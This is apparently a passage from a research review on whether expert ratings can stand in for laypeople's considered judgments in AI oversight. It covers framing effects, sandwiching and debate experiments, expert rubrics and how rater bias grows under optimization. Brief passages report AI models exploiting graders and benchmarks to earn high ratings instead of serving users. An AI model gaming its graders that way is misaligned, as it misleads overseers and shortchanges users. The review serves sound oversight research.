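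The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of how many people would "die," 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of how many would "be saved." The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect were not detectably less susceptible to it. Velleman's worry about different presentations of the same facts therefore applies to experts as well as laypeople.

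Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider whether these responses are reasonable, since people might read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200," which makes the safe program more attractive. But then the same wording should have had the same effect whenever it appeared. Instead, the first scenario still influenced participants' answers to a second one with the opposite wording. For example, those who read "be saved" after "die" chose the gamble more often than those who read "be saved" first.

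On the disease question, the philosophers' support for the gamble varied by 47 percentage points with the wording. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an expert verdict (E) as a stand-in for laypeople's views after extended reflection. A researcher could conclude that informed laypeople agreed with philosophers or disagreed sharply with them, depending on which wording the philosophers saw.

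Reflection changed some answers. Participants who received the instructions rated the two boxcar cases as equally bad 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. But reflection did not bring together the groups that saw the cases in different orders, whose answers differed about as much as they did without the instructions.

The groups might eventually have agreed. Someone who condemns flipping the switch only because she has just read about pushing a hiker might change her answer once she saw how she would have answered in the other order. To test this, researchers could show participants both sets of answers, ask them to resolve the difference and interview them again weeks later. If the groups still disagreed, the order would have affected the conclusions they reached on reflection, not just their early answers.

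General principles may be more stable than judgments about cases. In an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases changed the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect by 16 percentage points. This doctrine says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In the 2015 experiment, the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 32% of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Asking experts about principles instead of cases would therefore reduce the problem at best.

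### What an expert could predict

The formal model by Cailloux and Meinard helps separate questions that have one answer from those that don't. In their terms, a position is "justifiable" for a person if at least one decisive argument supports it, meaning one that the person would never consider defeated by any counterargument. It is "untenable" if every argument for it is always defeated by some decisive argument. A question is "clear-cut" when every position on it is either justifiable or untenable.

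Suppose Ana is deciding whether a medical chatbot should offer users their survival odds. She first says yes, because people need to plan. Then she hears that the numbers would frighten some users, and she switches to no. Finally she hears that users can decline the offer, and she accepts this reply so firmly that nothing would ever persuade her to give it up. Together, the need to plan and the right to decline now make a decisive argument for the offer, and the only argument against it always fails. Ana would reach the same conclusion if she heard about the frightened users first.

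Here an expert could predict a single answer. A physician who knew the arguments and how Ana reacts to them could forecast that she would say yes, even if she had said no in an initial survey. The forecast might still have to specify a date, because Cailloux and Meinard allow the relevant arguments to mean either those available now or all those that anyone could ever raise. On the first reading, a new argument next year could change Ana's deliberated judgment.

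Other questions have more than one stable answer. In another of Cailloux and Meinard's examples, two equally credible weather forecasts disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, and the person has no other evidence. Both "it will rain" and "it won't" are justifiable. The arguments don't favor either side, so this doesn't make the person incoherent. An expert can list the justifiable answers, but to predict how many people will give each one, the expert needs to know something else, such as which forecast people tend to hear first.

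A public deliberation could have the same problem. Suppose 44% of the public and 60% of experts initially support a policy. Two briefings are equally accurate and balanced, but the first lowers public support to 40% and the second raises it to 60%. The movement ratio (g, the share of the initial distance to the experts that the public covers) is −0.25 with the first briefing and 1 with the second. The same expert verdict would therefore seem misleading in a study that used the first briefing and perfect in one that used the second. If each briefing is equally likely, the errors in percentage points are as follows.

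| Prediction | Error if support ends at 40% | Error if support ends at 60% | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial poll (44%) | 4 | 16 | 136 |
| Expert verdict (60%) | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Average of the two endpoints (50%) | 10 | 10 | 100 |

For any single forecast f, the average squared error is

(f − m)² + v

where m is the mean of the possible endpoints and v is their variance. Here m is 50 and v is 100. Better knowledge of the public can reduce the first term to zero, but the second remains unless the forecaster knows which briefing the public will receive. It is more informative to report the whole distribution, an equal chance of 40% and 60%, than the average. An overseer who heard only "50%" would expect an evenly divided public, which neither briefing would produce.

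Organizers could estimate v by randomly assigning participants to different balanced briefings or orders of discussion. If the groups reach similar conclusions, a single forecast is adequate. As a small example, the British workshops with and without an expert session produced similar conclusions, though they didn't vary the briefing itself.

In the hardest case, the person never settles on an answer. Ben is choosing between surgery, a daily drug and waiting, and he ranks them differently on each of three considerations.

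| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Surgery | Drug | Waiting |
| Comfort | Drug | Waiting | Surgery |
| Convenience | Waiting | Surgery | Drug |

Ben gives up an option whenever he notices that another is better on two of the three considerations. Surgery beats the drug on survival and convenience, so he chooses surgery. Then he notices that waiting beats surgery on comfort and convenience, so he decides to wait. But the drug beats waiting on survival and comfort, and surgery still beats the drug. Each argument loses to another, so none is decisive, and no option is either justifiable or untenable. More time wouldn't settle the choice, because he would keep repeating the same cycle.

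Cailloux and Meinard's proof that a question is clear-cut assumes there are no circles like this one. They call their original conditions "quite heroic" and relax them so that only a core set of arguments has to meet them, but Ben's circle would be in the core. Their framework does offer a practical way to let the person choose the procedure. Before starting, an analyst can ask whether the person agrees to certain rules, such as not changing an answer because her mood has changed. That would help someone whose answers depend on her mood, but not Ben, who is applying his own rule consistently.

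A physician could predict what Ben would say if the conversation stopped after a particular comparison, but his answer would depend on which comparison came last. There is no final answer to predict, and even a probability for each treatment would only describe when people tend to stop talking. Ben could break the circle by deciding that survival matters most, and he would then choose surgery. Nothing in his present views requires that decision, so the physician should explain how the treatments compare and ask him what matters most.

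## With time and AI help, do laypeople reach the experts' answers?

Unlike Ben's choice of treatment, many questions, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, have a stable answer. On these questions, researchers can measure whether laypeople reach the same answers as experts. Most recent experiments of this kind come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. Unlike members of most citizens' assemblies, the participants often have an AI assistant that knows more than they do but is sometimes wrong.

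### Sandwiching

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set it out in detail:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants and less than the experts, but doesn't reliably use what it knows.
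2. The participants try to get good answers from the model by questioning it, training it or using any other method. They can't consult experts or anything that experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well.
4. The experts examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. If the result falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again.

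In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or textbook. The model has learned from more medical research than any clinician, but also from outdated and debunked claims. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same. They are in a similar position to people supervising a future AI that outperforms every expert, except that here someone can check the outcome.

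This design counts participants as successful only if they reach the experts' answer. That is reasonable for a question like the correct dose of a drug. But if participants study how frankly a chatbot should tell patients about bad odds, they may conclude that it should be franker than physicians recommend. The experts would count this as a failure, even if most patients would agree with the participants after studying the question. A low score could therefore mean either that laypeople were unable to reach the experts' answer or that they had good reasons to reject it.

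Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants could chat with the model but not train it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which ranges from high school to professional subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
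|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People with the model did better than either alone, but these figures come from only four people per task. Each group originally had five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading). Both had outscored the model at its best, so they didn't fit a design in which participants lack knowledge or skills that the model can supply. But excluding them also removed people whom the model might not have helped. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers can't do. Even so, the group got 19% of the exam questions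 wrong when it reported the highest possible confidence.

A later reanalysis of the conversations makes the result look less promising. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had sent the model more than one message. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

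Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 right. Alone, the person scores 55%. With this strategy, the person copies the model's answers to those 60 questions instead. If the model is right on 60% of them, that gives 36 correct answers rather than 15, for a score of 76%. Both scores are close to the real ones, although this person never evaluated anything the model wrote. The person's advantage over the model alone would disappear once a better model also knew the other 40 answers.

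### More time without help

Laypeople might fall short of experts only because they are in a hurry. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, studied this by collecting fast and slow answers from the same people. They aimed to train a program to predict the slow answers, which makes the project the closest thing to a direct attempt to forecast what people would conclude with more time. Ought, the research group that ran the project with Oxford researchers, explains on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment can take five hours. The researchers therefore planned to collect many quick judgments and only a few slow ones, and have the program learn how the two are related.

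More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one task, participants answered estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and couldn't look anything up. They had 15 seconds to enter a probability, another minute to revise it and three more minutes to revise it again. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. They had 30 seconds for the first answer, 90 more for the second and six more minutes for the third. The verdicts of professional fact-checkers, which Evans and colleagues describe as especially slow expert judgments, counted as the correct answers here.

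Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other, while those who were confident at first seldom changed their minds. The table shows each method's average squared error in predicting a person's slow answer (lower is better).

| Prediction of the slow answer | Political claims | Estimation puzzles |
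|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| The correct answer, softened to people's usual confidence | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Best program, using other judgments but not the correct answer | 0.123 | 0.098 |

For the political claims, the second row uses the expert verdict as a forecast of considered lay judgment. It does much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, because people were rarely certain even when they leaned the right way. If someone gives a true statement a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% has one of 0.04. But the softened version of the same verdict predicted the political answers better than any of the programs did. The fact-checkers' verdicts therefore helped to predict what laypeople would conclude, once the forecast allowed for how confident laypeople usually are.

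These figures don't show whether the expert verdict beats a person's own first answer, because Evans and colleagues hid most of those first answers from the programs. They also concluded that their data were unfit for the purpose, and gave three reasons. Fast and slow answers were so similar that there was little change to predict. Individual results were so noisy that the best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally skilled, so the programs could learn little about who would answer differently. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the programs also couldn't learn to recognize a hard question from its wording. The program with the lowest error on most tests ignored both the wording and the person's identity.

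Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that require more research, where a little extra work improves the answer a little. They also suggest questions that aren't purely factual. They had tried to collect judgments of this kind by asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but volunteers gave too few answers. A program that predicted those judgments would have come closer to forecasting what people want on reflection.

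Eight minutes is a short time to check a political claim. People had longer on GPQA, a test with much harder questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect.

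Guessing alone would produce a score of 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the share of answers they really know is

(score − 25%) / 75%

That is 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, so the non-experts still scored far below the experts after half an hour of searching. The test is close to a worst case, because its writers chose questions that a web search wouldn't answer. Its best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, exaggerates the gap further by including only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Relying on one expert is also risky, since a single expert would have missed about a third of the full set.

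### Consulting an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues found that people who consulted an AI model did no better than they would have by copying its answers, even though a model could supply knowledge that a web search doesn't. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers picked questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Participants got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterward. Copying the model every time would have given them 75%.

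Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This helped when the model was wrong, probably because it made people less willing to follow the model. But the difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, wasn't large enough to rule out chance.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of research per question. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful, so better ones might have helped.

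Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. That group is too small to show that the AI's answer made no difference, especially as individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any part of it. Showing laypeople an expert's verdict before they study a question could cause the same problem. After hours of research, they might agree with the expert only because they had seen the verdict first.

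A simple formula shows why it is hard to improve on a good adviser. Suppose that the adviser is right on a share m of two-choice questions. A layperson rejects a share c of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, choosing the other option each time. The layperson's accuracy is then

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)c

This is higher than m, the score from copying every answer, only when

c / r > m / (1 − m)

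A layperson improves on the answers of an adviser who is right 75% of the time only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. A person who catches many of a weak model's mistakes could therefore make a strong model's answers worse.

### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that defending a false answer is harder than exposing one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 skeptics. In 448 sessions, a participant questioned two debaters over three rounds. In another 448, a single AI adviser argued for an answer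 that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants who accepted the scientific consensus did much better with debate than with the adviser (71% against 56%). Those who distrusted it scored 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate, but the skeptics had started only two points lower.

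The single adviser is easy to beat because it is wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants rejected the adviser's answer in about 37% of sessions where it was wrong and 16% where it was right. At those rates, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would have scored about 72%. That is less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer, and close to the 71% in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Participants might have behaved differently with a better adviser. Debate has yet to show a clear advantage over such an adviser, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten consulting a modern model that gives its own preferred answer.

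Participants also kept their original true-or-false answer in about 74% of the debates and finished with the correct answer in 70%. Their first answers therefore predicted their final answers slightly better than the experts' verdicts did.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In five experiments, 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s only funded early research, when it restricted an existing market.

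Among people who each read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, so debate corrected some misconceptions. But the debate readers' final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The debate readers also started 10 points lower than the people with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve.

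Combining several people's answers helped more, just as averaging lawyers' estimates improves their predictions of jury awards. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterward. But when small groups discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. A citizens' assembly takes days, so this result doesn't show that longer discussion is useless.

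Using AI systems as the judges would be cheaper. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of people like their participants, and these judges got 78.5% of the claims right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. The higher accuracy is useful for finding the truth, but it is an error if the goal is to learn what laypeople would conclude, because the simulated laypeople agreed with the experts more than real ones did.

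### Helping people say what they want

The target in all of these experiments is a fact, but in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed it to what the user wants. They focused on people who ask an AI to build a website but can't write or check a professional specification. Their system divides the job into small topics and asks the user to choose or rank a few options on each. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care", and earlier answers shape later questions.

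With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specifications met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues emphasize this 54% relative improvement. But Google's coding tool met 46% without asking the user anything, so the gain over that tool was only about 9 points. The gains over an ordinary conversation were 17 points with GPT-5 and 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

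An AI played the user in these tests, and another did the grading. Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, and the specifications again improved as that person answered more questions. The researchers had fixed the requirements for every case beforehand, mostly by working backward from existing websites. The results suggest that simple questions can draw out preferences a person already has. But real customers often discover what they want while considering the options, and how the system phrases them could influence what they decide.

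### Answers that laypeople can check

For the factual tasks, the movement ratio (g) is the share of the initial distance to the experts' answers that people covered. The table uses the official answer to each question as the expert verdict, so complete agreement with the experts would be 100%.

| Task and type of help | Correct before | Correct after | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reading, chat with a model | 49% | 77% | 0.55 |
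| Exam questions, chat with a model | 57% | 75% | 0.43 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, chat with a model | 55% | 71% | 0.36 |
| Little-known science, AI debate | 41% | 58% | 0.28 |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debate | 63% | 70% | 0.19 |
| COVID-19 claims, one AI adviser | 61% | 60% | −0.04 |
| Little-known science, one AI adviser | 51% | 49% | −0.05 |

Only timed reading exceeds 1/2. Above that level, the expert verdict predicts the final result better than people's first answers do. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the models and numbers of options differ. The advisers in the last two rows argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the "before" and "after" figures in the first two rows come from different questions.

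But reading plausibly comes first because people can check answers against the text. Bowman and colleagues' participants could ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then search the story for it. Even if they hadn't had time to find the passage themselves, they could recognize that it settled the question. They found the model less helpful on questions that called for interpretation, such as what the story's message was, because no single passage could confirm the answer.

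Earlier debate experiments fit this explanation fairly well. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had access to a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. But short debates about a text didn't help in the first experiments, so having a text to argue from isn't always enough.

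The same difference can arise within one subject. One of Recchia and colleagues' Lojban questions asked which of two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better, and the two differed only in the verb. A person who could never have written the sentence can look up both verbs in a dictionary. By contrast, a difficult physics problem may require a long chain of reasoning in which a non-expert can confirm the formulas but can't tell whether they apply. Checking the easy parts could then do harm, as when the study's participants became more confident in wrong answers.

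Laypeople are therefore most likely to reach an expert's answer when they can find the evidence for it, understand it and recognize it as decisive. If they can't judge the evidence without the expert's training, they may keep their first answer even with more time or a persuasive assistant, or they may adopt the expert's answer on trust. Even checking all the facts perfectly may not settle a question of value.

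## When can expert evaluations stand in for people's idealized preferences in AI oversight?

Developers already use expert ratings to judge AI systems on questions that mix facts with values, such as whether an answer to a worried patient is helpful. The experts' authority is easier to defend in some of these uses than in others.

### Where experts set the standard

Many tests rely on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that specialists write for grading answers to a particular request. Physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice. In GDPval, a test of economically valuable work from the same year, professionals choose which of two pieces of work they prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) cite both tests and add that rubrics can provide the reward signal in training. When a rubric is used this way, the physicians who write it influence how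 the model behaves as well as how it scores.

Some organizations judge AI work by their own professional standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch's staff are both the experts on this work and its customers, so their verdict doesn't stand in for anyone else's, whereas a physician who grades advice to strangers is judging on their behalf.

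TASTE measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Its developers hope a good predictor could replace some of the researchers' feedback. If a company did the same with health advice, errors could enter both when an AI stood in for physicians and when physicians stood in for patients who had studied the matter.

### Reasons for and against

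Experts know things that most people would need years to learn. Skilled outsiders scored far below experts on GPQA's science questions, even after half an hour of web searching. Someone who likes a chatbot's advice to combine two drugs would presumably change their mind on learning that the combination is dangerous, and a pharmacist can predict this without convening a panel. But the pharmacist's training doesn't determine how much risk a person in severe pain should accept for relief. Pharmacists may know from experience what such patients accept, but that is a reason to ask them to predict patients' choices rather than give their own preference.

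Expert evaluation also takes less time than deliberation, though it can still take a lot. For TASTE, four researchers each spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion to rate the proposals for every five prompts, or about 90 researcher-hours for 135 proposals. A citizens' jury of 30 people meeting for four seven-hour days would spend 840 person-hours, often on a single question. No developer could do that for every answer a chatbot gives, but a developer could send a small random sample of answers to deliberative panels and use the results to correct the experts' ratings of the rest.

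Another argument is that experts apply the same criteria from one answer to the next, so a model trained on their ratings doesn't receive contradictory signals. But members of a profession can agree because they share a bias. If physicians consistently overrate cautious answers, the model will learn to be too cautious. The best reply is that a consistent bias is at least easy to measure and subtract.

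Some biases come from experts' interests. A physician might favor answers that send people to a doctor, out of habit or fear of blame. Researchers might favor proposals that use their own methods. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' past preferences, the models often based their predictions on which techniques a particular researcher liked. This doesn't prove that the researchers were biased, but a developer should check for such patterns. Excluding raters with a direct stake or pairing raters with opposing interests would help, unless the whole profession shares the interest.

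Experts also differ from the public in background and outlook. TASTE's ten researchers came from one fellowship program and one research center, and Baig and colleagues caution that the group's views may not represent those of other safety researchers. Background matters more when the evidence is thin or the question is partly about values than when the question is a settled factual one, such as the boiling point of water. Giving more weight to underrepresented experts can't correct for a narrow panel if nobody on it holds the missing view.

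The last objection is that the people whose preferences are at stake never agreed to let these experts speak for them. People often delegate decisions to professionals, but a patient can question a doctor, refuse the advice or find another doctor. A chatbot's users usually don't know who wrote the rubric and can't choose a different author. A developer could partly answer this objection by asking a citizens' panel which kinds of question to leave to experts and on what conditions, which would cost far less than asking the panel about every answer. Users should still be able to reject the result for themselves, in keeping with Yudkowsky's rule that an informed person's refusal is final.

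### Can experts settle the facts and the public the weights?

One compromise is for experts to estimate what would happen under each option and for the public to decide how much each consequence matters.

Suppose a chatbot could send every user with a certain symptom to an emergency room. Physicians estimate that for every 1,000 users, this policy would catch 8 serious illnesses that would otherwise go unnoticed and cause 200 unnecessary visits. If w is the number of unnecessary visits that would be as bad as missing one serious illness, then

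net benefit = 8w − 200

A panel of citizens studies the matter and sets w at 40. The net benefit is 120, so the chatbot should send people to the emergency room. If the physicians had decided alone and set w at 20, the net benefit would have been −40 and they would have rejected the policy. Both groups accept the same facts but disagree about w, and a physician who gave only an overall verdict would have concealed this. The same kind of disagreement seems to have divided laypeople and experts over acrylamide.

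Splitting the question also lets a developer reuse the panel's work. If a later study finds that the policy would catch only 4 illnesses, the net benefit falls to −40, and the developer can change the policy without assembling another panel.

But some facts already contain a value judgment. Someone has to decide which visits are "unnecessary", and a patient whose negative test ended weeks of worry may disagree with the physicians' definition. Words that developers often put in rubrics, such as "helpful", "manipulative" and "safe", have the same problem. To reduce it, the public could help choose and define the outcomes before the experts estimate them.

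Experts also make a value judgment when they decide how much evidence they need to call something a fact. A physician who calls a symptom harmless when 95% sure has implicitly accepted a 5% chance of error. The remedy is for experts to report the probability and let the public set the threshold.

Sometimes the weights people assign depend on how they learn the facts. Few people know how they would trade a longer life against the side effects of a treatment they have never had. They may form an opinion only when they read a briefing, which experts usually write. Two accurate briefings could lead people to different weights, so the experts would influence even the part of the question that the public is supposed to decide.

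For some predictions, it is also unclear who the experts are. Economists, for example, have no special authority on whether a government would keep its promise to return the revenue from a carbon tax, even though that is a factual question.

Baig and colleagues' recordings of the researchers' discussions show how often these problems can arise even among specialists. Different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new settings caused 23% of disagreements, and giving different weight to a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty caused 21%. Someone had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and didn't know about relevant earlier research in 9%. More information can correct misreadings and gaps in knowledge. Different weights call for a decision about priorities, and different expectations may persist until someone does the research.

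The division therefore works best for outcomes that people can define and count, such as missed illnesses, and worst for a single overall quality score, which is the easiest kind of rating to collect.

### How reliable are the experts?

A developer should check whether experts agree with each other before asking whether they agree with the public. TASTE is a good example because its designers worked hard to obtain agreement. Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with those of two other researchers who hadn't taken part in that pair's discussion.

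| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than the 50% expected by chance only when researchers were strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons. This is a reason for developers who collect expert ratings to also ask how confident the experts are.

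For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models ranged from about 41% to at most the high 50s. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable 5.

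Most of the models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues report that every model except Fable 5 was within two standard deviations of chance, and Fable 5's score is at the edge of this range. An overseer shouldn't yet use any of these models in place of the researchers.

The 77% also measures how often researchers agree with each other, not how often they recognize good research. As with judges and juries, if their mistakes were independent, researchers could agree at that rate while each picked the truly better proposal 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score only 87%, with about 12 of the 92 pairs marked wrong. If the researchers share mistakes, a perfect model would score even lower.

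Tests that score results avoid this problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE couldn't detect such an advantage because it counts every departure from the researchers' preferences as an error.

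However, TasteVal gives participants a problem with a measurable score, whereas a safety researcher must also decide which problems are worth solving. Nobody can yet measure whether a proposal will prevent a disaster ten years from now, and no laboratory result can show how frankly patients want to hear bad news. Human judgment has to be the standard for such questions, but not necessarily expert judgment.

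### Why optimization makes a small bias worse

A small bias may do little harm when a developer is only checking which of two existing models gives better answers, but it can do much more when the developer trains a model to earn high ratings. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, while a consistent bias rewards the same feature every time, so the model learns to produce more of it.

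Suppose informed patients would value each of the first three warnings in a medical answer at 1 point, and each additional warning at −0.1 points because it is a slight nuisance. Suppose also that physicians overrate every warning by 0.2 points.

| Warnings in the answer | Value to informed patients | Physicians' rating | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
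| 13 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Training on the physicians' ratings gives patients what they want up to three warnings. Each warning after the third raises the rating by 0.1 points and lowers the answer's value to patients by the same amount. The answer with 33 warnings has the highest rating in the table, but patients would find it no better than one with no warnings. The physicians' bias per warning was the same throughout, but a test on ordinary answers with one to three warnings would have found that the physicians ranked them exactly as informed patients did.

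Real physicians would notice that 33 warnings are absurd, which would limit the damage. But developers often have an AI grader apply the physicians' criteria, because people can't read millions of answers during training. The grader may miss this problem, and it can add its own biases. TASTE instructed judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models focused on that anyway. Judging by their explanations, it drove 42% of their predictions on pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Switching the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. A laboratory that used such a grader to select research would tend to get proposals that stuck closely to the question, whether or not they were good.

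Optimization against graders may already be affecting what users receive. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one observer's impression rather than the result of a controlled test.

Objective benchmarks can reduce dependence on human raters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. They chose problems that benchmarks could measure partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors pass on hard-to-supervise tasks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of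 28 experienced researchers. Because agents can also exploit a benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized against, in longer conversations and on larger models.

A developer who trains on expert ratings should do something similar. If the physicians' ratings rise during training while a separate panel of informed patients sees no improvement, the model is probably exploiting a difference between the two groups' judgments.

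### Deliberation as the standard

An overseer could check whether an AI changes people's opinions in the way that deliberation does, instead of asking experts which opinions it should encourage. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this idea with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals from four Deliberative Polls. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. This standard is attractive partly because people who disagree about the right tax rate might still agree on a fair way to form an opinion about it.

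Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of participants discussed the topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

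Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original Deliberative Poll. The two were positively associated (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and p = 0.01 for the chatbot proposals). The control group showed no detectable association, so the positive association probably came from discussing the topic.

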